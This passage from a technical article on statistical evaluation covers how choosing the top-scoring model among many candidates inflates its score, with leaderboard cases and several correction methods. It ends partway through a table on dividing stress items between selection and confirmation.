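27 related variants need the same threshold as roughly 5 to 19 independent ones. This reduction in the threshold is useful but modest, because even the most similar variants in the table need a much larger lead than a single model does.

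The correlation is easy to overestimate. Yang and Chen use the lowest correlation between any two variants rather than the average, because even one unusual variant in a pool of near-copies adds another chance of a high score by luck. The correlation must also be calculated for the score used in the ranking. In one family of five variants, the correlation was about 0.9 when they pooled all the test items from two benchmarks, but 0.46 for the average of the two benchmark scores. The smaller benchmark had 9% of the items but contributed 91% of the noise in that average, and the variants agreed much less on it. When Yang and Chen treated the subjects in the larger benchmark as a sample from a wider range of subjects, the correlation rose to 0.92. A team with its own item-by-item results can avoid these assumptions by using the bootstrap maximum.

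Yang and Chen also examined 394 pairs of neighbouring models from different developers on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models. In 391 of them, the higher-ranked model's lead was not significant even without a correction for private testing. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors. Most of the doubt about these ranks therefore comes from ordinary sampling noise, which would remain even if every developer had tested only one model. Models many places apart can still differ clearly.

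Private testing matters for the few leads that pass the first test. The top model led by 2.61 standard errors, which is enough if its developer chose it from at most 13 to 17 variants, depending on how correlated they are. It would not be enough for the best of 27 unless every pair of variants had a correlation of at least 0.69, or 0.85 after allowing for uncertainty in the other estimates. Nobody outside the company can check how many variants there were or how correlated they were. The calculation also assumes a fixed set of variants, so it does not cover a developer who keeps making new ones in response to the scores.

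### Where the figure of 27 comes from

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. They found 27 private Meta variants on the main site in March 2025, shortly before Meta released its Llama 4 models, and another 16 on the site's leaderboard for models that process images. They could not see the variants' scores, so the count shows how many variants Meta could have chosen from, but not how much choosing among them raised the published score.

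To show the risk, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the margins of error overlap, and the 17-point gap is only about 1.1 standard errors. But a developer can still exploit differences of this size by keeping the better score.

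In simulations in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, private testing raises the best score by 50 to 100 points. LMArena, which runs the site, objects that such figures depend on how much the variants are assumed to differ, and estimates the boost at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. If the copies' margins of about 21 points are 95% intervals, the best of 27 equally good variants with independent errors would score about 20 points too high. The larger simulated gains probably include selection gain, because some of the simulated variants really were better.

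LMArena also argues that the bias disappears as users cast new votes after a model's release. This is right in principle, since the new votes act like a confirmation set, but the early score can attract attention before they correct it. LMArena said that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would label the released model's score provisional until the model had received another 2,000 votes.

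### How far a test result goes

Correcting the test makes it harder for a lucky candidate to pass, but does not change any candidate's score. In the running example, reliability is one half, so a measured gap of 2.8 points between two candidates reflects a true gap of 1.4 points on average. A team that finds this gap significant can say that the winner is better, but not that it is 2.8 points better. Teams that report only significant leads tend to report the most exaggerated ones.

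A non-significant lead does not show that the candidates are equally good. Hemerik stresses that failing to reject a hypothesis does not support any claim. In the running example, the true scores of the best and worst candidates differ by 3.7 points on average, yet the test confirms the winner on fewer than one stress set in 100. To show that two candidates are within 1 point of each other, the team would need the roughly 8,600 items calculated earlier.

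## Choosing when no candidate is clearly best

In the running example, a significance test confirms the winner on fewer than one stress set in 100, but the team still has to deploy a model. Unless it knows something else that separates the candidates, it should deploy the top scorer. *The optimizer's curse* points out that the curse makes the estimate of the winner's performance too optimistic but does not make the decision a bad one.

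### Why the top scorer is still the best guess

A candidate's expected true score is the pool average plus the reliability times its measured lead over that average. When the team measures all the candidates equally well, the reliability is the same for each, so every lead shrinks by the same proportion. The candidate with the highest measured score therefore also has the highest expected true score.

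This guess is often wrong. With 500 items, the higher scorer of any two candidates is truly better only 75% of the time. But every other choice costs more on average, as these calculated figures for the running example show:

| Choice | Average regret |
|---|---|
| A random candidate | 1.87 points |
| The runner-up on 500 items | 0.87 points |
| The top scorer on 500 items | 0.55 points |
| The top scorer on 2,000 items | 0.20 points |

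With 500 items, the winner's score is too high by 1.32 points on average, more than twice the regret. Viakhirev and colleagues found a larger gap between the two in real pools. When they used 64 shared items to choose among eight digit classifiers that differed only in seed, the winner's score was inflated by 1.1 points and the regret was 0.3. On MMLU-Pro, the inflation was 3.5 points and the regret was 0.4.

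There is also a proof, cited in *On the Problem of Finding the Largest Normal Mean under Heteroscedasticity* (Gupta and Miescke, 1986), that the top scorer is the right choice when the noise is normal, independent and equally large for every candidate. In that case, no other rule that treats the candidates alike has a better chance of finding the best one, whatever their true scores are.

Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, are more critical of choosing the top scorer. They trained 50 copies of each of 20 medical image classifiers, varying only the random seed. In all 20 cases, some copies scored above average on the validation data, which teams normally use to choose a model, but below average on the test data, or the reverse. They conclude that choosing the copy with the best validation score is arbitrary and "potentially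 harmful" to patients.

The second part of that conclusion goes too far. Even in the running example, where half of the variance in scores is real, a third of the candidates would score above average on one set of 500 items and below average on another. If validation scores carried no information at all, choosing the top scorer would be as good as choosing a copy at random. It would do harm only if high validation scores tended to go with low test scores.

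The gain can still be small. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) tested this on probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. Choosing the seed with the lowest validation loss, instead of the median seed, cut the test loss by 0.008 on average across designs, and by 0.003 for the median design. By comparison, the test loss was 0.064 for a simple linear design and 0.025 for the best design. The seed with the lowest test loss was often much better than the chosen seed, but some of that advantage was probably luck, because the same test data was used to pick that seed and to measure its advantage.

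### When the top scorer is the wrong pick

The argument for the top scorer fails if the team has measured some candidates less precisely than others. Suppose the evaluation of candidate A crashes after 125 of the 500 items. On those 125, A scores 3.2 points above the average candidate. Candidate B finishes all 500 and scores 2 points above the average. With the running example's assumptions:

| Candidate | Items | Measured lead | Reliability | Expected true lead |
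|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 125 | 3.2 points | 0.2 | 0.64 points |
| B | 500 | 2.0 points | 0.5 | 1.00 points |

B is the better choice, although A has the larger measured lead. A would need to score more than 5 points above the average on its 125 items to overtake B. If possible, the team should run A on the other 375 items.

Gupta and Miescke show that when some scores are noisier than others, choosing the top score can be worse than choosing at random. In the earlier example, where ten of 20 equally good candidates had twice the noise of the rest, each of the less noisy ten had the top score only about 1% of the time. If one of those ten were better than all the others by a tiny margin, a random draw would pick it 5% of the time. Testing it on even more items would make it less likely to have the top score, because it would get a high score by luck less often.

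Unequal noise also makes the choice depend on the team's goal. *Invidious Comparisons* (2020) notes that different ways of weighing mistakes can then lead to different selections. Suppose two candidates have the same expected true score, but one was tested on fewer items. That one is more likely to be excellent and also more likely to be poor. A team looking for the best model in the pool might choose it, while a team that has to avoid a bad model should take the other. When all the measurements are equally precise, the top scorer suits both teams.

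An average score can also hide a rare but severe failure. A 1-point lead means ten more correct answers per 1,000 items. If a severe failure does as much harm as 100 ordinary errors, one extra severe failure per 1,000 items does about ten times as much harm as that lead prevents. A failure this rare may not appear at all among 500 items, so the team needs a separate test for it.

Candidates with identical scores can fail on different items. In *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), two copies with different seeds got the same score on 1,000 test items but disagreed on 17 of them. A team should therefore read the items on which its leading candidates disagree, especially if some errors are much worse than others.

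The top scorer may be worse on another requirement, such as speed, memory use or fairness. The team should weigh that disadvantage against the expected true lead. In the running example, the winner's measured lead over the runner-up averages 0.65 points, of which 0.33 points are real. If the winner has a known disadvantage that matters more than a 0.33-point lead, the runner-up is the better choice.

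### Ways to break a tie

If the leading candidates are too close to separate, the team can test them again on new items. Adding 500 items for all 20 candidates would reduce average regret from 0.55 to 0.34 points. The team should rank the candidates on all 1,000 items, because using only the new ones would discard half of the evidence. The team can't then use the new items to confirm the winner's score.

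A test aimed at a known difference between candidates may be more efficient than a longer general test. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) trained several kinds of control software for a robot arm, including copies that used the same amount of data but different seeds. Copies of one kind, ACT, differed no more than chance would explain, but copies of another, SmolVLA, differed more, mainly in whether the arm started moving at all. Checking only whether the arm starts would be quicker than running the whole task and might separate the SmolVLA copies better.

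The team could also write down a tie-break rule before it sees the scores. For example, among the candidates within 1 point of the top score, it could deploy the one with the smallest accuracy gap between patient groups. If two are still tied, it could choose the one with the lower seed number. Without a rule fixed in advance, someone could look for a criterion that favours the model they already prefer.

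Tie-breaks lose little when the candidates are close. In the running example, picking at random among the top three would lose 0.28 points on average compared with picking the top scorer. A tie-break on fairness or robustness could easily be worth more than that if the team measures it well. If the second measurement is noisy, the chosen candidate's result on it will also look too good.

The ordinary validation score is often a poor tie-break. In Lockfisch and colleagues' study of retinal scans, the copies' validation accuracy varied by only 0.2 to 0.3 points, while their test accuracy varied by 3 to 6 points. The test set was smaller, but unlike the validation set, it also contained equal numbers of each diagnosis. Lockfisch and colleagues compare this change in balance to a stress test that reveals differences hidden by the validation data.

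### Combining the candidates

The team can also avoid the choice by deploying an ensemble, which combines the outputs of several models. Bosma, Peeters and colleagues (2023), in *Reproducibility of Training Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Analysis*, trained seven ensembles of five models for each task and compared them with their individual members. The table gives average scores out of 100, with standard deviations between training runs in brackets. The Dice score measures how well a predicted outline of an organ overlaps with an expert's.

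| Task | Single models | Ensembles |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing prostate cancer (AUC) | 87.3 (1.0) | 89.5 (0.8) |
| Diagnosing pancreatic cancer (AUC) | 88.6 (2.2) | 90.3 (1.2) |
| Outlining the prostate (Dice) | 85.8 (1.7) | 87.4 (0.6) |
| Outlining the pancreas (Dice) | 81.2 (0.2) | 81.5 (0.1) |

The ensembles reduced the standard deviation by a fifth to two thirds. These reductions are imprecise because a standard deviation estimated from seven runs can easily be wrong by a factor of 1.5. The single models also differed in more than their seeds, since each ensemble member trained on a different four fifths of the data.

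The ensembles also had higher average scores, with a gain of 2.2 points for prostate cancer. Picking the best of five single models would have gained at most about 1.2 points (1.16 × 1.0), even if the team could identify it without error. Combining models can therefore be better than choosing among them, although models trained on identical data may gain less from it. Running five or more models is too slow for some uses. Bosma and colleagues give radiotherapy planning and real-time tracking as examples.

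An ensemble can also decline to answer when its members disagree and leave the decision to a doctor. Lockfisch and colleagues required all five members to agree. For one blood cell classifier, two single copies gave the same answer on 99.6% of images. Two ensembles of five each answered 99% of the images and agreed on every image that both answered. For a breast ultrasound classifier, single copies agreed on only 88.5% of images. Ensembles again agreed whenever both answered, but each left 29% of the images to a doctor. Agreement does not guarantee accuracy, because some of the worst ultrasound copies made the same mistakes.

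### What happens when the team retrains

In the running example, half of the winner's lead is real, but even that half is specific to this trained model. If the team later retrains on updated data, the new model is another random draw from the pipeline, with an expected score of 70%.

Reusing the winner's seed is unlikely to preserve its lead after the data or code changes, though the evidence is mixed. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* found no SmolVLA seed that was consistently better across different amounts of training data, and only a hint that one ACT seed was weak. But *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) found that some seeds did consistently better than others across several conditions on COGS, a test of whether language models can interpret new sentence structures. With one training method, the best of ten seeds scored 73% and the worst 54%. The paper still advises comparing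 methods on the same set of seeds and not tuning the seed. A team that retrains should train and test a new batch of candidates.

A claim about the deployed model is therefore different from a claim about the pipeline that produced it. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) draw this distinction in *The MultiBERTs*, and they released 25 copies of BERT, trained with different random seeds, so that researchers could study the training procedure. They judge a procedure by its average score over seeds and estimate the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling both the seeds and the test items. In the running example, the figure to report for the pipeline is 70%, the average of all 20 candidates, not the winner's 72.6%.

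Standard tests often fail to separate the two claims because they resample only the test items. Bosma and colleagues used such a test to compare retrained copies of the same ensemble and found a significant difference in 26 of 174 comparisons (15%), against the 5% expected by chance. These results are false alarms if the claim is that one training method is better than another. They may be correct if the claim is only that one trained model is better, which is what matters for deployment.

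*Random effects during training* (2024) trained 50 copies of a model for each of three tasks outlining parts of medical scans. On held-out data, the best copy significantly outperformed 0% to 76% of the others, depending on the task. Some of these differences are probably due to luck, because the best copy was chosen using the same held-out data.

Competitions usually compare one trained model per team. Bosma and colleagues simulated retraining the top five entries in a prostate cancer competition and found that the winner would come first again only 38% of the time. That figure is probably too high, because the simulation treated each published score as the entry's true average, and the winner's score had probably benefited from luck.

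Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, simulated how seed variation affects comparisons between methods, adding a standard deviation of 1 point for each method's seed to the usual test-set error. Differences of 1 point remained unreliable at any test-set size, and a difference had to exceed 3 points to be convincing.

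More test items cannot solve this problem because they do not reduce the variation between seeds. Even with unlimited items, the difference between two methods would have a standard error of √(1² + 1²), or 1.41 points, and a measured lead of 1 point would have a 24% chance of favouring the worse method. Training six copies of each method would reduce that chance to about 4%.

Sanchez and colleagues warn that their results may be too pessimistic for large test sets. They based the 1-point figure on studies with at most a few hundred test cases, where part of the measured spread between seeds is noise from the test set. Their formula also accounts for that noise separately, so it counts some of the noise twice. The true spread can be much smaller than the measured one; for Jordan's smaller BERT, it was 0.21 points. With a spread that small, a large enough test set could make a 1-point difference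 reliable even with one copy of each method.

Where seeds matter more, a lucky one can look like a major improvement in method. *The FID Lottery* (2026) trained image generators from many seeds. For the largest model, the luckiest seed needed 1 million training steps to reach the quality that the unluckiest reached after 2 million. A researcher who happened to compare those two runs could report that a useless change had doubled training speed. Two randomly chosen seeds would usually differ by less, but even the smallest gap between the luckiest and unluckiest seeds was equivalent to training 1.25 times as fast.

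## Correcting the winner's score without new items

Fresh items are the best way to measure the winner's true performance, but a team may have none left. It can still correct the winner's score using its existing table of right and wrong answers. The correction methods rely on different assumptions, and some estimate the performance of the selection process, not of the chosen model.

### Shrinking the lead

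The simplest correction keeps only the share of the winner's lead that is likely to be real:

corrected score = pool average + reliability × (winner's score − pool average)

In the running example, the winner typically scores 72.6%, the pool average is 70% and the reliability is one half. The corrected score is 70 + 0.5 × 2.6, or 71.3%. Statisticians call this shrinkage. It is an empirical Bayes method, because it uses the pool's scores to estimate what to expect of a candidate before seeing that candidate's own score. The formula does not need a term for the number of candidates, because a winner chosen from 100 tends to lead the pool average by more than one chosen from 20, and so already loses more points.

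The weak step in this method is estimating the reliability. In the running example, the range of 0.14 to 0.77 found earlier gives corrected scores from 70.4% to 72.0%. The estimate is also slightly biased, because with 20 candidates, dividing the noise variance by the measured variance overstates the share of noise by a factor of 19/17 on average. The James–Stein estimator, the classical form of this method, corrects this by multiplying that share by 17/19. If the measured variance is smaller than the noise variance, the team should set the reliability to zero and report the pool average.

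Shrinkage can leave far too much of the winner's lead in place when the pool contains a failed training run. In the earlier example of such a pool, the formula would keep 1.9 points of the lead, but only 0.5 points are real. Removing obviously failed runs before calculating the average and the reliability avoids most of this error.

Efron (2011), in *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias*, uses a more flexible version, which does not require the true scores to follow a normal distribution:

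expected true score = measured score + e² × slope of the log density of measured scores

The density describes how common each measured score is. Higher scores become rarer near the top of the pool, so the slope is negative and the correction lowers the winner's score. If the measured scores follow a normal distribution, the slope is −lead/(s² + e²) and the result is ordinary shrinkage. Otherwise, the correction depends on the shape of the distribution near the winner, and a failed run far below has little effect on it. Estimating the slope takes many scores, so the method suits genetic studies with thousands of measurements better than a pool of 20 candidates.

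A reader who knows only the top score, the number of candidates and the number of items can't use shrinkage. *Accounting for multiplicity in machine learning benchmark performance* (Møllersen and Holsbø, 2023) gives the exact distribution of the top score when all the candidates are equally good and their errors are independent. If 1,000 classifiers each have a true accuracy of 90% and are tested on 3,000 items, the top score averages 91.7%. A better classifier, with a true accuracy of 91.05%, would reach that score only about one time in ten.

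Working backwards from an observed top score gives a rough correction, but it usually corrects too much when the models share test items, because it treats the error that all the candidates share as luck specific to the winner. In the running example, it would lower 72.6% to about 68.7%, which is below the pool average.

### Resampling fewer items

A bootstrap estimates the inflation without first estimating the true spread. The team resamples the 500 items with replacement, as in the maxT test, and finds the top scorer on the resample. It then subtracts that candidate's score on the original stress set from its score on the resample. The average difference over several thousand resamples is the estimated inflation. The reasoning is that a resample differs from the stress set in roughly the way the stress set differs from an unlimited set of items.

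The bootstrap estimate of the inflation is too low when candidates are nearly tied, because it treats the measured scores as true scores. Even if 20 candidates are identical, chance spreads out their scores on the original set. The lucky ones start each resample ahead, so they often win without being lucky again. In this case, the bootstrap estimate is on average only 71% (1/√2) of the real inflation. Adding items does not raise this percentage, because the accidental gaps and the noise in the resamples shrink at the same rate.

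The remedy is to draw fewer items than the set contains. A score on 22 items is so noisy that the accidental gaps from the original set hardly affect who wins. The noise is then too large, but by a known factor, so the team can scale the result back. If it draws m of the n items each time:

estimated inflation = √(m/n) × average excess of the resample's winner

Xu and colleagues use this method, called the m-out-of-n bootstrap, to correct leaderboards. They set m to n raised to the power 0.9, which is 268 for 500 items. Under the normal model used for the running example, the average estimates in percentage points would be:

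| True spread | Actual inflation | 500 items drawn | 268 items drawn | 22 items drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.87 | 1.32 | 1.51 | 1.83 |
| 1 | 1.32 | 1.08 | 1.30 | 1.79 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.97 | 1.69 |

Very small resamples work well when the candidates are identical, but they hide real differences and so correct too much when the candidates differ. Drawing 268 items is almost exactly right for a true spread of 1 point. The best size depends on the true spread, which the team does not know.

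Xu and colleagues prove that the method removes the main part of the bias as the number of items grows, if the models fall into exactly tied groups with clear gaps between them. They call this an idealisation. They warn that some bias can remain, and that the method may correct too much, in a pool like the running example, where true differences are about as large as the noise.

### Applying it to a leaderboard

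On SWE-bench Verified, the 0.9-point correction lowers the scores of the two models tied for first, out of 173, from 79.2% to 78.3%. Because of the tie, the correction is the average of the adjustments for first and second place. The adjustment for first place alone was 1.12 points.

The adjustment also depended on the size of the resamples. With 12 problems per resample instead of 268, it rose from 1.12 to 1.91 points for first place. Xu and colleagues stress that the adjustment stayed positive at every size they tried, on all 14 benchmarks they studied. But the size they chose always gave the smallest adjustment in the range, so a team using the method should report results for several sizes.

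The same resamples show how uncertain the ranking is. The two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of them, and the third-placed model in 26.4%. For each model, Xu and colleagues found a range covering at least the middle 80% of its ranks, then grouped models whose ranges had a rank in common. The top tier contained 13 of the 173 models.

The size of that tier is a rough guide at best. Raising the level from 80% to 99% expanded it to 29 models. The tier shrank to four models when the resampling allowed all problems from one software project to shift together. A tier is also not a confidence set, because the ranges do not guarantee that it contains the best model.

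To check the correction, Xu and colleagues divided each benchmark's tasks into random halves. They ranked the models and calculated the adjustment on one half, then scored the chosen model on the other. They repeated this 200 times per benchmark and averaged the errors so that only the systematic part remained. Across the 14 benchmarks, the correction reduced the average size of this error from 2.38 to 0.73 points.

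The improvement was uneven. On SWE-bench Verified, the error fell from 1.96 to 0.18 points. On a set of 50 instruction-following tasks, it fell from 7.83 to 3.22, which left much of the inflation in place. On 50 airline customer-service tasks, the method corrected too much, and an overstatement of 4.35 points became an understatement of 1.59. Two benchmarks with a clear leader had little inflation to begin with, and the correction made the average error slightly larger.

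### Splitting the items to measure the drop

A team can also directly measure how much a winner's score drops on items not used to choose it. Guan (2018), in *Test Error Estimation after Model Selection Using Validation Error*, randomly splits the items in half, picks the best candidate on one half, and records how much worse it does on the other. The procedure then swaps the halves and averages the two drops.

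The average drop is too large to subtract directly, because a winner chosen on half of the items benefits more from luck than one chosen on all. If the leading candidates are tied, choosing on half of the items inflates the winner's score √2 times as much, so Guan divides the drop by √2 before subtracting it from the winner's full score. The proof requires every candidate to be either practically as good as the best or clearly worse. The running example does not meet this condition, and the correction there would average 1.52 points instead of 1.32 and give a score of 71.1%.

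Guan's other method adds noise to the scores instead of splitting the items. It picks the winner from scores with a little noise added, then estimates the winner's performance from scores with a larger multiple of the same noise subtracted. If the original errors are normal and their covariance is known, the two sets of scores are independent, so the luck that helped a model win does not bias its estimate. The method repeats this 100 times and averages the results. It does not require a clear separation between good and bad candidates.

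However, Guan's default settings also add independent noise as large as the error in a whole score, which would hide the small differences between candidates that share their items. In the running example, the method would estimate about 70.7%, the average true score of a model chosen from a much noisier ranking. A team with similar candidates should reduce this noise.

Xu and colleagues compared four corrections on 100 simulated leaderboards modelled on SWE-bench Verified, where they knew each model's true score. The half-split correction was similar to Guan's but averaged over 200 splits. The last column gives the root mean squared error, which includes both the remaining bias and random error:

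| Correction | Remaining bias, in points | Total error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.41 | 1.97 |
| Reduced-size bootstrap | 0.21 | 1.55 |
| Ordinary bootstrap | 0.46 | 1.62 |
| Repeated half-splits | 0.06 | 1.64 |
| Empirical Bayes | 1.10 | 1.75 |

The biases have standard errors of about 0.15 points, so the reduced-size bootstrap and the half-splits are both compatible with no remaining bias. The half-splits had a larger total error because their adjustment varied more from one leaderboard to the next. No correction could have reduced the total error much, since even subtracting 1.41 points every time would have left an error of about 1.4 points.

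Empirical Bayes removed only 22% of the bias, probably because the 173 models varied widely in ability. That spread makes the overall reliability look close to 1 even though the leaders are nearly tied. A failed run has much the same effect in a pool of 20. Candidates from a single pipeline are usually more alike, which is closer to what shrinkage assumes, so this result is weak evidence against using shrinkage on copies of one model.

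### Intervals that allow for selection

A corrected score still needs an interval to show its uncertainty. The usual 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of the measured score, tends to be too high for a winner. In the running example, it contains the winner's true score about 91% of the time, and the true score lies below it 8% of the time instead of 2.5%. For the 20 identical models tested on separate items, the interval misses the true score 40% of the time, and when it misses, it is always too high.

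One solution is to make the intervals wide enough to cover all 20 true scores at once with 95% probability. The winner's interval is then valid whichever candidate wins. For the 20 identical models, each interval extends 3.02 standard errors on either side of the score, which is 6 points instead of 3.9. The method is simple, but it makes the interval just as wide when one candidate is far ahead and selection has caused almost no bias.

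*Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2024) studies confidence intervals that condition on the candidate having won. This means considering only hypothetical repetitions of the stress test in which the same candidate comes first. With the other candidates' scores held fixed, the winner's score must be above the runner-up's, so it follows a normal distribution with everything below the runner-up's score cut off. The interval contains the true scores that would make the observed score unsurprising under this cut-off distribution.

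The interval is close to the ordinary one when the winner is far ahead, because the cut-off then removes almost nothing, but it can be very wide when the winner is barely ahead. In that case the winner's score is just above the cut-off, where a much worse candidate would also usually score on the rare occasions when it won, so the data cannot rule out a low true score.

Suppose the winner of the 20 identical models scores 83.7% and the runner-up 82.8%, their expected values. The ordinary interval runs from 79.8% to 87.6%, and the conditional interval from about 67% to 87%. The conditional point estimate, which is equally likely to be too high or too low, is 81.3%, much closer than the winner's score to the true value of 80%. If the winner led by 6 points, the conditional interval would extend only 0.2 points lower than the ordinary one.

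Conditioning requires the interval to be right 95% of the time for each possible winner considered separately, but a team usually needs that accuracy only across all the intervals it reports. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey therefore also propose a hybrid, which starts with a very cautious interval for all the candidates at once and then applies the conditional method within it. In the example, the hybrid's lower limit could not fall below about 76.4%.

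Zrnic and Fithian's locally simultaneous inference widens the interval to allow only for candidates that could plausibly have won. The result is close to the interval for all 20 candidates when many are nearly tied, and close to the ordinary interval when a single candidate is well ahead.

Shrinkage can give a shorter interval if the team trusts its model of the pool. With a known reliability of one half, the running example's 95% interval is 71.3% plus or minus 3.8 points. This is slightly narrower than the ordinary interval because the other candidates' scores add information. Allowing for uncertainty in the reliability would widen it.

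### Estimating the selection rule

Some methods estimate how well a way of choosing models performs on average, which is useful to a team that plans to repeat the process, for example by training and testing 20 new candidates every month. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces one such method, SIREN, for language models whose developers have searched for a better prompt or program and have a shortlist of versions to choose from.

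SIREN runs after the search is over, on items the search didn't use. It splits these items randomly into two halves and applies a softmax function to the scores on one half to give each version a weight. Higher scorers get more weight, but no version gets all of it. SIREN then uses these weights to average the versions' scores on the other half. It repeats this for ten random splits and averages the results. The result is the expected score of a rule that picks a version at random, using these weights as probabilities.

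Zhang and colleagues use softmax weights because intervals for a rule that picks the top scorer can be too narrow. In a simulation with two versions and 500 items, nominal 95% intervals for that rule contained the right value as little as 89.8% of the time. The problem was worst when the versions were close but not equal. The winner then often changed from one split to another, and the bootstrap did not capture the resulting jumps in the score, so it understated the standard deviation by up to about 15%. With softmax weights, coverage stayed between 93.7% and 96.0%.

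But the weights also change what SIREN measures. In their main experiments, Zhang and colleagues used a softmax temperature of 1 with accuracies on a scale from 0 to 1, so a difference of a few percentage points barely affects the weights. In the running example, the top scorer on a half would get a weight of about 5.2%, compared with 5.0% for an average candidate. SIREN would therefore report about 70.0%, the pool average, although the deployed winner has an expected true score of 71.3%. Lowering the temperature would give the top scorer more weight, but it would also bring back the jumps that made the intervals too narrow.

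This difference in targets affects how to interpret the published comparisons. On mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, the winner's measured score averaged 3.1 points above the softmax rule's score when the developers searched for prompts at random, and 1.4 points above it with a more sophisticated search. Much of that gap appears to come from the winner being better than the average version, not from inflation. Zhang and colleagues compared each estimate with its own target in 176 cases and found an average error of 0.22 points for the winner's uncorrected score and 0.24 for SIREN. With more than 1,000 items per subject, the uncorrected score was already accurate.

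The advantage of a method like SIREN is clearer when two teams have tried different numbers of versions. In another simulation, all versions of both systems were equally good, but one team tried 50 and the other tried three. The team that tried 50 had the higher top score 94% of the time. That score was inflated by 4.0 points, while SIREN's estimate for the same system was off by 0.3 points.

A team that always deploys the top scorer can apply the same idea without the softmax weights by picking the winner on one half of the items, scoring it on the other half, and averaging over many splits. In the running example, this would average 71.1%, slightly below the 71.3% expected of a winner chosen on all 500 items, because a ranking on 250 items is less reliable.

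### Choosing a correction

The methods differ in what they estimate, what they require and how they can fail:

| Method | What it estimates | What it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinkage | The chosen model's true score | A good estimate of reliability | Corrects too little if a failed run or a very mixed pool inflates the spread |
| Reduced-size bootstrap | The average inflation of the top score | Item-by-item results and a choice of resample size | Can correct too much when the leader is clearly better |
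| Half-split correction | The average inflation of the top score | Item-by-item results | Corrects too much when true differences are similar in size to the noise |
| Conditional interval | A range for the chosen model's true score | Scores with roughly normal errors and a known covariance | Becomes very wide when the leaders are nearly tied |
| Repeated splitting, including SIREN | The average score of a selection rule | Items that played no part in creating the candidates | Describes a different rule from the one the team used |

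For 20 copies from one pipeline, shrinkage is a reasonable first choice. The reduced-size bootstrap can serve as a check because it does not need an estimate of the true spread. In the running example, both give 71.3% on average. If they disagree widely on a real stress set, the team should look for a failed run or an unusual distribution of scores before reporting either figure.

None of these methods removes the shared error, because the table of results does not show whether the items were easier than usual. Splitting the items does not help either, because both halves come from the same set. In the running example, the shared error's standard deviation of 1.8 points is larger than the 1.3-point correction for selection.

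The methods also cannot correct the scores if the team used the stress set to guide training. They all assume that each candidate's score is right on average before anyone picks a winner. If the team studied the failures on these items and added similar examples to the training data, the whole pool may score 3 points higher on this set than it would on new items. Shrinkage would then pull the winner's score towards an average that is 3 points too high.

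## Confirming the winner on held-out items

Every correction that reuses the selection items depends on assumptions about the pool of candidates. A team can avoid those assumptions by holding out some stress items as a confirmation set, but this leaves fewer items for choosing the winner.

### Why the confirmed score is unbiased

Suppose the team has chosen candidate 7. If the confirmation items are independent of the selection items, candidate 7's chance of getting a confirmation item right is still its true stress score, because the choice depended only on the selection items. Its confirmed score therefore equals its true score on average. The same is true of any other candidate the team might have chosen.

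This argument holds for any number of candidates and any selection rule. The team could have trained 20 models or 20,000, and chosen the winner by top score, tie-break or vote. The usual 95% interval is also valid without correction for selection.

In the running example, a winner chosen on 500 items scores 72.6% on those items and 71.3% on new ones, on average. Still, when a team confirms the winner on 1,500 new items, the confirmed score is higher than the selection score more than a quarter of the time, so seeing no drop does not show that the selection score was unbiased.

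A confirmation set measures the performance of the particular model the team will deploy. Cross-validation, which repeatedly retrains a model on part of the data and tests it on the rest, instead estimates the average performance of models trained in the same way on other data (Rink and Brannath, 2022, *Post-Selection Confidence Bounds for Prediction Performance*).

### Conditions that the team has to meet

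The confirmed score applies to one frozen model. If the team retrains the model, rewords its prompt or compresses it to save memory, it has to confirm the new version. Singh's comparisons showed that even compression can change many answers.

The team can use the confirmation set only once. If a disappointing score leads them to choose another model, the confirmation items have become selection items, and each further use makes them less reliable for confirming a winner.

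The confirmation items must also be independent of the selection items, which is easy to get wrong when items come in groups. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, give the example of 600 short segments of brain recordings from 30 people. If the model will be used on new people, the segments count as 30 independent units, and all the segments from one person must stay on the same side of the split.

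Splitting each template's items between the two halves can leave much of the selection bias in place. Suppose a team wrote 1,000 items by filling in each of 100 templates ten times, and put five items from each template in each half. The correlation within a template is 0.2, as in the earlier template example, and the other assumptions are those of the running example. The winner's selection score would be 2.0 points too high as a measure of performance on new templates. Its confirmed score would still be 1.1 points too high, because a candidate that was lucky with a template in one half would tend to be lucky with it in the other. Putting all of a template's items in the same half removes this bias from the confirmed score.

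The right unit to split by depends on what will be new when the model is in use. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) assembled ten datasets for testing models on data that differ from their training data. It separated training and test data by hospital for tumour images, by camera for wildlife photographs, by reviewer for product reviews and by repository for computer code. A team can divide its stress items in the same way, but it may have few groups to divide, as with the tumour images, which came from only five hospitals.

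The team should assign the groups to the two sets at random. If it holds out the newest cameras instead, the winner's score may drop because images from those cameras are harder. The team can check for this by also running some of the losing candidates on the confirmation set, as long as the results cannot change its choice. *4Cast Lab* (2026), an application for statistical analysis, similarly compares the model it chose by cross-validation with all the others on the test set, using Holm's correction, and never changes its choice based on the results.

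### Dividing 2,000 items

Suppose the team in the running example has 2,000 stress items. Using more of them for selection helps it choose a better model but leaves fewer for measuring that model precisely. The table gives calculated averages for four ways of dividing the items. The last two columns give the winner's chance of passing each of two one-sided tests at the 5% level. One tests whether the winner's true score is above a release threshold of 68%. The other tests whether the winner is better than the current model, which is assumed to have a true score of 70% and to disagree with each candidate on 10% of items.

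| Selection items | Confirmation items | Selection gain, in points | Standard error of confirmed score, in points | Chance of clearing the threshold | Chance of beating the current model |
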